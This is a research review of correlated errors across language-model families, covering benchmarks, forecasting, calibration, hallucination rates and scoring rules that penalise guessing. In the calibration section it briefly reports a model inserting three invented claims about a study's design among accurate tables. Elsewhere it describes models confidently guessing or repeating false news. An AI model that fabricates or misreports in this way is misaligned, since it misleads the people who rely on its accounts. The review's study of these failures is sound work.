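Models may also give the same wrong answer because of habits unrelated to the question. Two models that choose A whenever they are stuck will often agree without sharing any false belief. In *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, Ali (2026) compared which questions 24 models answered correctly and looked for patterns. Beyond overall skill, the largest pattern was a preference for certain answer letters. When Ali rotated the options, the pattern followed the letter and not the content. The pattern depended on one very small model, Llama-3.2-1B, and only a smaller effect remained without it.

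Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, tested the objection directly on data from the same two leaderboards. One of them, Nikhil Garg, also co-wrote *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. They used item response theory, a method from educational testing, which estimates the chance of a correct response as

P(correct) = Φ(a × θ + d),

where θ is the model's ability, d is how easy the item is, a is how strongly ability affects the result, and Φ converts the sum into a probability. They treated each answer option as a separate item that a model handles correctly by choosing it if it is right or rejecting it if it is wrong. A wrong option that tempts most models therefore counts as a difficult item.

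They then measured how strongly the models' remaining errors were correlated. Allowing for question difficulty greatly reduced the correlations, and some changed from strongly positive to slightly negative. On this evidence, most of the apparent overlap in errors could be due to how hard the questions were.

A second experiment shows why that conclusion may be wrong. The method estimates difficulty from the models' answers, so if every model makes the same mistake, it treats the item as difficult and finds no excess agreement. When Jo and colleagues included only OpenAI's models, which probably have much in common, the remaining correlations were no more than noise. The correlations reappeared as the researchers added other companies' models. The same happened with 40 versions of an older type of prediction program that the researchers had built to be alike.

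Jo and colleagues conclude that the HELM data can't distinguish models that share little from models that all share the same errors. They also prove that a sufficiently flexible baseline can explain any pattern of agreement. A claim that models agree "too much" therefore means little without a stated baseline and a list of the models used to estimate it.

### A baseline from other models

Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, estimated how tempting each question's wrong answers are from the answers of other models. They tested 38 models on ten benchmarks, including GPQA-Diamond, MMLU-Pro and Humanity's Last Exam. Each model answered every question five times. For each pair of models, they matched every answer from one with every answer from the other, giving up to 25 pairings per question, and calculated correlated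 wrong-answer agreement (CWA):

CWA = pairings with the same wrong answer / pairings with at least one wrong answer

In the ten-question test, with one answer per model, at least one model is wrong on five questions and both give the same wrong answer on two, so CWA is 2/5, or 0.40. The chance level is

expected CWA = p₁p₂ / (p₁ + p₂ − p₁p₂) × h,

where p₁ and p₂ are the two models' error rates. The fraction is the probability that both are wrong, given that at least one is, if their errors are independent. The last term, h, is the probability that two wrong answers to the same question from the other 36 models match, averaged over the questions that both models in the pair got wrong at least once.

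Suppose the other models give ten wrong answers to a question, eight of them B, one A and one D. Two answers drawn at random from those ten will match with probability (8 × 7) / (10 × 9), or 0.62. If the three wrong options were equally popular in a large sample, the probability would be about 0.33.

The final score has the same form as CAPA:

κ = (CWA − expected CWA) / (1 − expected CWA)

In the ten-question test, both error rates are 0.4, so the fraction is 0.16 / 0.64 = 0.25. If the wrong options are equally likely to be chosen, expected CWA is 0.083 and κ is 0.35. If h is 0.62, expected CWA rises to 0.156 and κ falls to 0.29.

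κ averaged about 0.14 across the ten benchmarks, both for the models whose open-ended answers were most similar in meaning and for those whose answers were least similar. Expected CWA was between 2% and 10% on eight of the benchmarks. If expected CWA is 5%, a κ of 0.14 means that the models give the same wrong answer in about 18% of the pairings in which at least one is wrong. The excess over the expected rate is well above zero, even after the correction for tempting answers.

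A positive κ doesn't prove that two models choose the same wrong answer more often than the appeal of that answer explains, because CWA also rises when they miss the same questions. The formula corrects for tempting answers, but it assumes that errors are independent across questions, so it doesn't account for some questions being harder than others. If the two models in the ten-question test had matched at the other models' rate of 62% on the three questions they both missed, CWA would be 0.37 and κ would still be 0.26. Nearly all of the observed κ of 0.29 therefore comes from missing the same questions. Tieman and Markou acknowledge that their measure combines the two effects.

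The baseline also comes entirely from language models. If all 38 models preferred the same wrong answer because of similar training, the correction would subtract that agreement as if the answer were simply tempting. A baseline from human answers to the same questions would help separate errors that people also make from errors peculiar to language models.

Tieman and Markou also tested whether the way models write predicts which pairs fail together. They collected answers to 100 open-ended prompts and compared them using file compression. Two texts with patterns in common take up less space when compressed together. Their distance is

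(C(xy) − min(C(x), C(y))) / max(C(x), C(y)),

where C is the compressed size and xy is the two texts joined together. If two answers compress to 600 and 500 bytes separately and 900 together, the distance is (900 − 500) / 600, or 0.67. The researchers removed the part of the distance that they could predict from versions of the same texts with the bytes shuffled, leaving mainly differences in how the texts were ordered.

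By this measure, κ averaged 0.167 for the most similar pairs and 0.086 for the least similar. After allowing for accuracy and similarity of meaning, the rank correlation between distance and κ was −0.216 (95% interval −0.309 to −0.122), and it was negative on all ten benchmarks. The relationship is consistent but weak, so distance would be only a rough guide for choosing two models that fail independently.

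### Correlated forecasts

Forecasting questions have no list of wrong options, and events usually settle the right answer. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for the probability of "yes" on 568 questions from the forecasting website Metaculus. Spiro calculated each error as the forecast minus the outcome (1 for yes, 0 for no). The correlation between errors was 0.82 for GPT-4o and Claude, 0.75 for GPT-4o and Gemini, and 0.74 for Claude and Gemini.

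The events took place between 2019 and 2025, so the models may have learned some outcomes in training. Spiro flagged a question as probably leaked if all three models were right and gave a probability above 95% or below 5%. After removing these questions, which made up 27.1% of the set, the average correlation on the other 414 was 0.78, compared with 0.77 on the full set. However, the filter misses a leaked question if only one or two of the models had learned the outcome, or if any model gave a less extreme probability.

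A bigger problem is that both models' errors include the same outcome, which makes them correlated even when the forecasts are unrelated. Suppose that half the events happen and two forecasters write down random probabilities with a standard deviation of 0.25. The outcomes have a variance of 0.25 and each set of forecasts has a variance of 0.0625, so the correlation between their errors is

0.25 / (0.25 + 0.0625) = 0.80.

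The correlation of 0.80 between random forecasters is within the range Spiro found, even though these forecasters have nothing in common. The real models did better than random forecasters, so 0.80 is not the right baseline for them, but the example shows that a high correlation alone can't establish a shared bias. Spiro compares the result with correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 between people, taken from earlier work by Mannes and colleagues. That comparison is fair only if the earlier correlations came from similar questions and the same formula.

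Spiro's data contain more direct evidence of a shared bias. All three models overestimated the chance of "yes", by an average of 7 percentage points for Claude, 12 for GPT-4o and 14 for Gemini. The models' pattern of bias across five subject areas also resembled that of human forecasters before ChatGPT's release (a correlation of 0.87). Five subject areas are very few for a correlation, but the result is consistent with models picking up common human errors.

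Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, avoid both problems. Their 113 questions were all settled after the models' knowledge cutoffs, and they compared the models' forecasts with each other instead of their errors. GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, gave forecasts close to Gemini 3 Pro's. Forecasts from Grok 4 and a version of gpt-oss-120b that the researchers had trained for forecasting differed more.

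Two similar forecasts can both be right, so this similarity is not direct evidence of shared errors. The models also worked from research gathered in advance, and shared evidence would make their forecasts more alike.

Aitchison and colleagues then looked for the best mix of five forecasts, scoring it on a scale where always saying 50% gets 0 points and perfect foresight gets 100. Excluding Grok 4 lowered the score by about 1.7 points, while excluding GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro lowered it by less than 0.1 each. Grok 4 was only third in accuracy on its own, so it helped the mix because its forecasts differed from the others. The researchers give no confidence intervals, and consider the ranking of the contributions more reliable than their sizes.

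### Similar answers to open-ended requests

Researchers can test whether models produce the same ideas even when many answers are acceptable, for example by asking for a slogan or a metaphor. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave 100 such requests to 25 models and collected 50 answers to each request from every model. They converted the answers into embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning, and measured how similar the embeddings were on a scale where 1 means identical.

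Two different models' answers to the same request had an average similarity of 0.71 to 0.82, depending on the pair of models. Randomly paired answers from the whole collection, mostly to different requests, scored 0.1 to 0.2. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o used some of the same phrases to describe an iPhone case. Jiang and colleagues concluded that models from different families converge on similar ideas.

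In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) argue that this baseline is too easy to exceed, because any two sensible answers to the same request share a topic, vocabulary and format. They reanalysed answers from 43 of the original models and looked for pairs of answers that responded to the same request with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. These pairs had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, depending on how the researchers identified different ideas. A score of 0.71 between two models may therefore mean only that both answered the same request.

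In their best-known example, Jiang and colleagues reported that metaphors about time formed two main groups, rivers and weavers. When Schaeffer and colleagues had Claude Fable 5 label 2,150 of the original models' answers, they found a river in 90.2% of them and weaving in just 3.3%, so one idea dominated and many others were rare. But time was among the least varied of 12 topics in a new test, so it is a poor guide to how models answer other requests.

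Jiang and colleagues also took the 50 most similar answers to each request and counted how many models had written them. The average was about eight. If every model had its own distinct style, all 50 would come from one model. Schaeffer and colleagues calculate that if it made no difference which model wrote an answer, the 50 would come from about 22 models. Eight is between these extremes, and it is impossible to tell whether it is high without knowing the figure for 25 independent writers.

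One effect remains under the stricter comparison: very similar answers to the same request are more common than differences in ideas would predict. In Jiang and colleagues' data, 61.2% of pairs of answers to the same request had a similarity above 0.8, compared with 20% or 32% of pairs with different ideas, depending on the method. The first share is 1.9 to 3.1 times the second.

However, the 61.2% comes from a test that compared each model's answers with other answers from the same model, so it is mainly evidence that models repeat themselves. The closest comparison for different models is between their average similarity of 0.71 to 0.82 and the 0.70 to 0.72 for different ideas. The gap ranges from almost nothing to about 0.1. The comparison is rough because the two sets of figures come from different selections of models and requests.

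Neither study establishes that models are less varied than people. "Time is a river" is an ancient metaphor, and human writers might also use it often. Schaeffer and colleagues ran a small pilot with paid online participants but discarded the answers because they suspected that language models had written most of them.

Models that write similarly also appear hardly more likely to make the same mistakes. Tieman and Markou used the same 100 requests and found that the excess in shared wrong answers was almost identical for the pairs of models whose writing was closest in meaning (0.141) and the pairs whose writing was furthest apart (0.139).

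### Same questions and same answers

The evidence indicates that models miss the same questions more often than they would if their errors were independent, but much of this overlap could come from some questions being harder than others. Models also choose the same wrong answer far more often than they would by choosing at random. It is much less certain that they do this more often than people would, because tempting options and errors in the answer key also produce matches, and the leaderboard studies did not give the same questions to people.

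The cause of shared errors matters to a developer who wants to fix them. Whatever the cause, a user who compares two models' answers risks trusting a wrong answer because both models gave it.

| | Both right | Both wrong | Same wrong answer | Share of matching answers that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent errors | 64% | 4% | 1.3% | 2.0% |
| More misses on the same questions | 70% | 10% | 3.3% | 4.5% |
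| Also the same wrong option 60% of the time | 70% | 10% | 6.0% | 7.9% |

In the first two rows, the models match on a third of the questions they both miss. The last row uses the 60% average from HELM. The models are no less accurate in that row, but an answer they both give is about four times as likely to be wrong as it would be if their errors were independent.

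## Why families share failures and where they differ

Two models can give the same wrong answer because they learned it from the same web pages, because their developers trained them in similar ways, or because one learned from the other's output. They may also have come to organise concepts similarly. The remedy depends on the cause, so cleaner web data, for example, would do little to correct a habit learned from rewards during training.

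If two equally accurate models from different families differ widely in how often they guess or how sure they sound, at least part of the failure depends on the developers' choices and is not an unavoidable result of building a language model.

### Four candidate causes

| Cause | How it could produce a shared failure | What it predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Overlapping web data | Developers collect many of the same pages, including the mistakes on them | Models already match after pretraining |
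| Common benchmarks and training recipes | Similar tests and rewards favour the same habits | Models match more after post-training, and less when one developer changes its recipe |
| Training on other models' outputs | A model imitates another's answers, errors included | A model matches its "teacher" most closely, even on odd answers |
| Similar internal representations | Models that predict text well come to organise concepts in similar ways | More accurate models match more, even if their training data don't overlap |

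Deliberately training a model on another model's outputs is called distillation. Developers can also do this training by accident, because the web now contains a lot of chatbot-written text. The accidental kind is hard to tell apart from ordinary overlap in web data.

An internal representation is the pattern of activations that a word or idea produces in a model. The leaderboard studies found that more accurate models agree more when they are wrong. Similar internal representations could explain this trend, but so could shared data and mistakes in the answer key. To test the first explanation properly, researchers would have to compare the activations directly, because models with different internal workings can give similar answers.

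### Similar answers before post-training

Fortier, Chen and West (2026), in *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, looked for the training stage at which a model's answers become alike. They gave Jiang and colleagues' 100 open-ended requests to four models from the OLMo 3 and Tulu 3 lines, using copies saved after each stage of post-training. Once a model had learned to imitate example answers, the average similarity among its answers was above 0.7 for most requests. Preference training and reinforcement learning raised this only slightly. But Schaeffer and colleagues found that answers with different ideas can also score about 0.7, so the scores alone are weak evidence.

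In a second experiment, the researchers counted ideas instead. They trained a pretrained Llama model with 8 billion parameters on 950 general examples and 30 metaphors that avoided the topics and images they planned to test. They then asked it for 100 metaphors on each of five topics. For four topics, one image, such as a river for time, was clearly the most common, although none of these examples had taught the model that image.

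Next, they added one metaphor for each topic to the training examples. When the metaphor used the model's favourite image, that image appeared in 48% to 92% of the new answers, compared with 1% to 12% for the sixth most common image. An implausible food image, such as "time is a sandwich", had no effect until the training data contained five to seven copies. A few examples can therefore strengthen a preference from pretraining much more easily than they can create one. However, commercial post-training uses far more data and could easily repeat an idea seven times.

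Fortier and colleagues also tested three pretrained models, Llama, OLMo and Qwen. The answers varied when the models were given a bare prompt to complete a metaphor. When the prompt began "Sure! Happy to help", as a chatbot's reply might, each model mostly produced a few images. All three compared doubt most often to a shadow and language to a bridge. For time, the most common image was a river in Llama and a thief in OLMo and Qwen. For nostalgia, the most common image was different in each model.

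These results suggest that many shared ideas come from pretraining, but they do not show that the ideas came from human writing. A prompt that sounds like a chatbot may lead a model to imitate chatbot text from the web. The experiments also tested metaphors, none of which is wrong, so applying the result to factual errors is an inference.

### One word from 105 models

In *The One-Word Census*, Parikh (2026) gave 105 models from more than 20 developers 96 prompts such as "Name a tree. Reply with one word only." Most models answered each prompt eight times. Oak made up 95% of the trees, hammer 95% of the tools and carrot 92% of the vegetables. When asked just to pick a word, models answered "serendipity" 46% of the time. Models that avoided the most common answer often agreed on a substitute. For example, mustard made up 91% of the condiments other than ketchup.

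The census compares exact words, so it avoids the problem with similarity scores. It also has a human baseline, which the studies of open-ended answers lacked. In 20 categories, the most common answer made up 69% of the models' answers and 36% of people's first answers. The people were American students from around 2004, and a broader group would probably have varied more.

Word frequency alone does not explain which answers models favour. Parikh found that the favourite was the most frequent candidate in only 14 of the 96 categories. "Potato" is a more common word than "carrot", yet it made up only 4 of 828 vegetable answers. On average, the favourite took 63% of the answers, compared with about 12% if models had picked words in proportion to their frequency. The preferences may still come indirectly from the web, for example if lists of typical vegetables tend to start with carrots.

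Published checkpoints of OLMo 3.1 32B help show when the preference develops. The pretrained model gave the field's favourite answer 23% of the time, and the share rose to 54% after imitation training. Later training stages changed it little. Part of the rise came from the model learning to answer in one word. To avoid this effect, Parikh compared the probabilities that pretrained models gave to about six popular answers in each category. The models already ranked the favourite first in 56% to 68% of categories, against 17% by chance, and imitation training did not increase that share.

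The pretrained OLMo model never chose "serendipity" in 199 valid answers, but it chose the word 14% of the time after imitation training. The word appears in 395 of that stage's 2.15 million training examples. In the examples about using software tools, it is the word that an artificial random-word tool returns most often. Popular answers can therefore come from different stages of training.

A developer can also make a model less typical. DeepSeek built V3-0324 and V3.2 on the same pretrained model. Parikh scored each by how probable its answers were based on the other models' answers. The geometric mean of these probabilities was about 33% for V3-0324 and 11% for V3.2, which made V3.2 the third most unusual of the 105 models. The gap narrowed when both models ran with as little randomness as possible, so it came mainly from V3.2 spreading its answers more widely. Product settings also matter.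 Of 25 models that let users turn reasoning off, 22 gave more conventional answers with it on.

### Shared errors about writing systems

In *The Digital Afterlife of Empires*, Fukui (2026) asked Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-4o, Grok-3-mini and DeepSeek-V3 ten yes-or-no factual questions about each of 300 writing systems, such as whether people wrote the script from right to left or used it for religion. For each of the ten questions, Fukui calculated how far each model's rates of false "yes" and false "no" answers departed from what guessing would produce. These departures correlated at 0.85 to 0.98 between every pair of models.

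All four models were wrong on 172 of the 3,000 yes-or-no questions. Given their error rates of 18.5% to 25.5%, they would all be wrong on only five or six if their errors were independent. This comparison is more useful than counting matching wrong answers, because wrong answers to a yes-or-no question always match.

Differences in question difficulty could explain much of the excess. Suppose a model has a 70% chance of getting each of 600 questions wrong and an 8% chance on each of the other 2,400. Its average error rate is then about 20%, as in the experiment. Four such models with independent errors would all be wrong on about 144 questions (600 × 0.7⁴).

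The answer key may also be wrong in places. Of the 172 shared errors, 75 are "yes" answers about religious use where the key has "no". Fukui acknowledges that experts could reasonably disagree about this feature. Without it, the correlations stayed high and 97 shared errors remained, but some of those are doubtful too. For example, the four models answered that ancient Egypt's demotic script ran from right to left, which the key marks as wrong because direction varied. Demotic normally ran from right to left, so the models' answer is at least defensible.

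Of the 97 errors, 62 credited a script with a feature it lacks and 35 missed one it has. Fukui treats this as a sign that models apply stereotypes of non-Western writing, which they learned from the same texts. But the comparison assumes that the correct answers were split evenly between "yes" and "no". If "no" was correct for most questions, the models had more chances to say "yes" wrongly. Shared web data are a plausible cause of these errors, but the study did not test this by varying the data.

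### Shared errors about cultures

The similarity looks even stronger in MacMurray van Liemt, Davani and colleagues (2026). *Cultural Authenticity* used a survey in which people in nine countries described what mattered most in their culture. It sorted the answers into 11 subjects, such as architecture, food and customs, and calculated each subject's share. It did the same with descriptions of those countries by Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku, then subtracted the survey shares from each model's shares. The resulting errors correlated at about 0.97 for every pair of models.

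The subtraction itself produces much of that figure, because the same survey shares are part of every model's error. Averaged over the nine countries, architecture took 45% of the survey labels and most other subjects took less than 8%. The standard deviation across subjects was about 12 percentage points. Suppose two models each spread their attention almost evenly, with random variations of 2 points that have nothing in common. The correlation between their errors would be

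12² / (12² + 2²) = 0.97.

The models covered the subjects more evenly than the survey did. This may be partly because the researchers recorded whether each subject appeared anywhere in a model's long description, and a long description will touch on most of them. MacMurray van Liemt and colleagues conclude that switching models would hardly help a user who wants a more authentic picture. This is reasonable if the problem is the even, encyclopedic coverage. The 0.97 figure does not show that the models make the same factual errors about a country, or that web data caused the match.

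### What would separate the causes

To separate the causes, a developer would have to change one at a time. Training two models with the same recipe on collections that share no pages would test the role of overlapping data. Training one pretrained model with two different recipes would test the role of post-training. A developer could also remove chatbot-written text from the training data, or use only pages from before ChatGPT's release in late 2022, and see whether the shared answers disappear. To test the role of internal representations, researchers would need to find a similar pattern in two models, alter it in both, and check whether the shared error changes.

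Outsiders can do little of this with the leading models. Companies rarely publish their lists of training pages, the source of their synthetic examples, their reward models, or the versions they rejected. Open projects such as OLMo publish their data and checkpoints from during training, which is why so much of the evidence comes from them. But their models are smaller, and Parikh says any conclusion about the leading models is drawn by analogy.

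The best-supported account is that pretraining supplies many of the shared preferences and imitation training brings them out and strengthens them. The evidence for this account comes from harmless choices, such as carrots and rivers. The evidence on actual errors is compatible with it, but difficult questions and faulty answer keys could also explain those errors. Distillation is a plausible explanation in individual cases. The evidence here hardly tests explanations based on internal representations.

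### Similar accuracy, different confidence

Comparing equally accurate models is an easier test because outsiders can do it without access to training data. In September 2026, Sánchez's *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* audited one leading model from each of six companies. Its 41 questions resembled an investment analyst's work. For instance, to decide whether a fund may buy more of an asset, a model had to find the rules in force on a certain date, the relevant clause and the fund's current value in separate documents.

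Each model answered every question three times with only the relevant documents and three times with a full folder that included irrelevant ones. It also had to rate its confidence from 0 to 100. The table covers all answers that included a confidence rating, and the averages were calculated from the published results.

| Model (developer) | Relevant documents: correct, % | Relevant documents: confidence, % | Full folder: correct, % | Full folder: confidence, % |
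|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 82.9 | 98.5 | 78.9 | 97.7 |
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 89.4 | 91.8 | 80.5 | 88.2 |
| GLM-5.3 (Zhipu) | 89.4 | 91.5 | 81.1 | 88.9 |
| Qwen3.8-Max (Alibaba) | 87.0 | 92.4 | 74.0 | 85.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 85.2 | 99.9 | 72.8 | 93.8 |
| Muse Spark 1.2 (Meta) | 82.9 | 95.6 | 74.0 | 94.5 |

All six models were overconfident on average, but by very different amounts. With the full folder, GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5 were about equally accurate, but GPT-5.6 Sol's confidence was 19 points too high, while Fable 5's was about 8 points too high. Qwen3.8-Max and Muse Spark 1.2 had the same accuracy, but their confidence differed by more than 9 points.

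Sánchez reports calibration mainly for answers with a stated confidence of 90 or more. In that group, GPT-5.6 Sol's stated confidence was about 98% and its accuracy was about 82%. With the relevant documents, Fable 5's stated confidence was 94.5% and its accuracy was 94.8%. With the full folder, its confidence was 93.5% and its accuracy was 88.9%. Fable 5 looks better calibrated here than in the table because these figures leave out its less confident answers.

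Fable 5 also ran out of its search allowance on 55% of its full-folder answers, compared with 20% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and had to answer with what it had found. That may have lowered its confidence, but the difference between the models was just as large when they had only the relevant documents and neither ran out.

Grading errors make the exact gaps uncertain. The software marked some correct answers wrong because of their format, such as "$8.4M" instead of "$8.4 million", and two questions were faulty. Under the original grades, models had stated at least 80% confidence in 72% of their wrong answers. Provisional regrading lowered this to about 50%. It also lowered the average correlation between models in which questions they got right, from 0.43 to 0.21, so a flawed grader can make families look more alike than they are.

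Good calibration on such a test doesn't guarantee honesty elsewhere. While helping to prepare the paper, Fable 5 presented accurate tables alongside three invented claims about the study's design, all in the same tone. Sánchez noticed the invented claims only because the account was inconsistent.

### Confidence that identifies the model

In October 2026, Lee found that a model's stated confidence often depended more on which model had answered than on whether the answer was right. In a test where six models matched exam answers to the writers' ages, average confidence ranged from 62% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 88% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4. Each model's confidence varied little between answers.

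Fable 5 was the only model that tended to be more confident when it was correct, and the correlation was weak (0.12). For GPT-5.6 Sol and DeepSeek V4, the correlation was close to zero. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4.5 and GPT-4o it was negative, from −0.14 to −0.27, so these models tended to be more confident when they were wrong. If a company had sent only these three models' low-confidence answers to a human checker, it would have tended to check the answers more likely to be correct.

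The test was small, and how closely a model's confidence matches its accuracy can vary greatly with the task. GPT-5.6 Sol's average confidence was within about a point of its accuracy when it matched ages without any background, but 16 to 19 points too high on the financial questions. Fable 5 was 27 points underconfident on the ages and slightly overconfident on the financial questions. But in both tests, Fable 5's confidence was lower relative to its accuracy than GPT-5.6 Sol's. ConfidenceBench also found large differences between models.

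Confidence can also differ between models from the same company. From GPT-4o to GPT-5.6 Sol, accuracy on the ages rose from 25% to 63%, while average confidence fell from 86% to 64%. GPT-4o never declined to answer, whereas GPT-5.6 Sol declined in 15 sessions, sometimes explaining that nobody can reliably tell a person's age from a writing sample. Lee thinks OpenAI may have trained for this deliberately. DeepSeek V4, also a recent model, showed no such caution, so newer models are not automatically more cautious.

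### How often models guess when they don't know

Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* measures factual knowledge and guessing with 6,000 questions in six fields. Its hallucination rate is easy to misread. It is not the share of all answers that are wrong. It covers only the questions that a model did not answer correctly, and gives the share on which the model answered wrongly instead of abstaining:

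hallucination rate = wrong answers / (wrong answers + abstentions).

The benchmark's main index runs from −100 to 100. Right answers raise the score and wrong answers lower it, but there is no penalty for abstaining. Three invented models show how the measures differ. Their index is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong.

| | Right, % | Wrong, % | Abstained, % | Hallucination rate, % | Index |
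|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledgeable guesser | 55 | 36 | 9 | 80 | 19 |
| Cautious model | 35 | 13 | 52 | 20 | 22 |
| Tiny model that rarely answers | 4 | 1 | 95 | 1 | 3 |

The guesser got 55 of the 91 questions it attempted right, so its 80% rate does not mean that four in five of its answers are false. The tiny model's 1% rate does not make it useful.

In the published results, different models lead on accuracy and on hallucination rate. In one set of results from Artificial Analysis, GPT-5.5 is the most accurate model, at 57%, with Gemini 3 Pro Preview at 56%. The lowest hallucination rates are from other companies' models, at 17% for a version of xAI's Grok 4.20 and 25% for MiMo-V2.5-Pro. In another set, the lowest rate is 1%, for MiniCPM5-1B, a model with about a billion parameters. Answering more questions correctly and guessing less are separate achievements, so a buyer needs to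 look at both figures.

The benchmark has shown this since its launch in November 2025, when Artificial Analysis announced that all but three models were more likely to hallucinate than to answer correctly. According to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*, Gemini 3 Pro led the index with 13 points, mainly because it was so accurate, but its hallucination rate remained high.

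In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models. On factual questions without web search, Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 declined to answer far more often than OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, which made more errors. Those models are now old, but the results show that the two companies had already struck different balances between answering and abstaining.

The clearest example of the effect of a developer's choices is the difference between GPT-5-mini and o4-mini, the two small OpenAI models that Kalai and colleagues compared. The models had similar factual knowledge, but by the formula above, GPT-5-mini's hallucination rate was 25% and o4-mini's was 97%. Because both are OpenAI models trained to predict text, neither the company nor that training makes frequent guessing inevitable.

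### False news claims and health advice

Chatbots also differ in how often they repeat false news. In August 2025, NewsGuard (2025) tested ten chatbots with questions built on false claims. NewsGuard's *AI False Claims Monitor* counts an answer as misinformation if it repeats the claim, even if it also advises caution.

The Decoder reports that the ten chatbots repeated false claims 35% of the time on average. Rates ranged from 10% for Claude to 57% for Inflection's Pi, with Gemini at 17% and ChatGPT and Meta's assistant at 40%. These percentages are consistent with 30 answers per chatbot, which would mean 3 false answers for Claude, 5 for Gemini and 17 for Pi. With so few answers, chance could easily explain the gap between Claude and Gemini, but it is unlikely to explain the gap between Claude and Pi. Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) adds that Claude's rate had not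 changed in a year, while Gemini's had risen from 7%.

On one question in the audit, six of the ten chatbots, including Claude, repeated a false story that a Moldovan politician had compared Moldovans to a flock of sheep. The story came from a network of about 150 pro-Kremlin websites. Web search can therefore give different model families the same false answer from a shared source, even if their training data do not overlap.

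The averages have since changed. NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) found that 11 chatbots repeated false claims a little more than 28% of the time in January 2026. In a later test with 30 questions about Chinese, Iranian and Russian propaganda, chatbots did surprisingly well, but some search engines' AI summaries warranted more caution (NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026)). Results can therefore depend as much on the product as on the company that makes it.

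A health audit in *BMJ Open* seems to contradict the wide spread between models. Daily Sabah reports that researchers gave Gemini, DeepSeek, Meta AI, ChatGPT and Grok 50 prompts each in February 2025, and rated 49.6% of the 250 answers as problematic. They found no statistically significant overall difference between the chatbots, although Grok gave more of the highly problematic answers.

The two results are compatible. The health audit left out Claude and Pi, which had the lowest and highest rates in NewsGuard's test. It also had only 50 answers per chatbot, about half of them problematic, so two chatbots would have to differ by roughly 20 percentage points for the gap to be distinguishable from chance. Its prompts also pushed the chatbots towards bad advice, which may have brought their results closer together.

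More precise tests can reveal differences between chatbots on health questions. *Assessment of vaccine information accuracy across large language models* (Siebielec and Raciborski, 2026) tested four chatbots in March 2026 with 90 multiple-choice questions about vaccination. Gemini answered 98% correctly and ChatGPT 86%, and the differences among the four were statistically significant (p = 0.0049). The scores measure only accuracy, so they can't show whether ChatGPT scored lower because it had less knowledge or because it was more likely to guess.

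## Testing and training that reward admitting uncertainty

A test can separate a lack of knowledge from a habit of guessing if it deducts points for wrong answers. Kalai and colleagues list national exams that have done this, including India's JEE and NEET and, in earlier years, the American SAT. The instructions state the penalty, so candidates can work out when a guess is worth the risk.

### Confidence targets

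Kalai and colleagues propose that each test question for a language model include a confidence target, t, and an instruction to answer only if the model is more than t confident. A right answer would earn 1 point, "I don't know" would earn 0, and a wrong answer would lose t/(1 − t) points.

If the model's best answer has a probability p of being right, the expected score for giving it is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t).

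The expected score from answering is above 0 only when p is greater than the target t, so the model does better to abstain when p is below t. When t is 0, wrong answers carry no penalty, and the rule becomes ordinary right-or-wrong grading.

| Target | Penalty for a wrong answer | Expected score at 60% sure | At 80% sure | At 95% sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| 75% | 3 | −0.6 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
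| 90% | 9 | −3.0 | −1.0 | 0.5 |

The 2025 preprint lists a penalty of 2 for the 75% target, but the formula gives 0.75/0.25, or 3. With a penalty of 2, answering would raise a model's expected score whenever it was more than about 67% sure, so a model that was 70% sure would gain by ignoring the instruction.

The *Nature* version mostly uses an equivalent scale, on which a right answer earns 1, abstaining earns t and a wrong answer earns 0. Kalai and colleagues call a question "open-rubric" if the test-taker can see how errors and abstentions are scored. If testers hide the penalty, a model must use one level of caution for every test, which will be too high for some and too low for others. If they state it, one model can do well at any penalty, even an arbitrary one. Kalai and colleagues want established tests such as SWE-bench to state the penalty in their instructions, because separate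 hallucination tests rarely reach the main leaderboards.

### Two models in a new order

On SimpleQA, o4-mini was slightly more accurate than GPT-5-mini but gave far more wrong answers. The table shows the *Nature* results for both models, rescored in points per 100 questions.

| Penalty | GPT-5-mini | o4-mini | Always abstaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16.0 | 20.6 | 0 |
| 1 (50% target) | −4.8 | −56.2 | 0 |
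| 3 (75% target) | −46.4 | −209.8 | 0 |
| 9 (90% target) | −171.2 | −670.6 | 0 |

GPT-5-mini outscores o4-mini once the penalty exceeds about 0.08 points, but at all three targets it still scores below a model that never answers. A model scores above 0 only if its accuracy on the questions it attempts exceeds the target, t. GPT-5-mini was right on 43% of the questions it attempted, and o4-mini on 21%. Neither model was told about a penalty, so both might have abstained more under a stated rule.

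### Whether models follow a stated rule

Kalai and colleagues tested this with four frontier models on SimpleQA. The table shows average points per question with a penalty of 1. The last column shows the scores with the consistency check described earlier, in which a model answers twice and abstains if its answers differ.

| | Rule hidden | Rule stated | Rule stated, with check |
|---|---|---|---|
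| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.43 | 0.46 | 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.05 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.02 | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.07 | 0.14 | 0.17 |

Stating the rule helped all four models, and with one exception they abstained more each time the target rose. They still didn't abstain enough, and without the check all four scored below 0 at the 75% and 90% targets.

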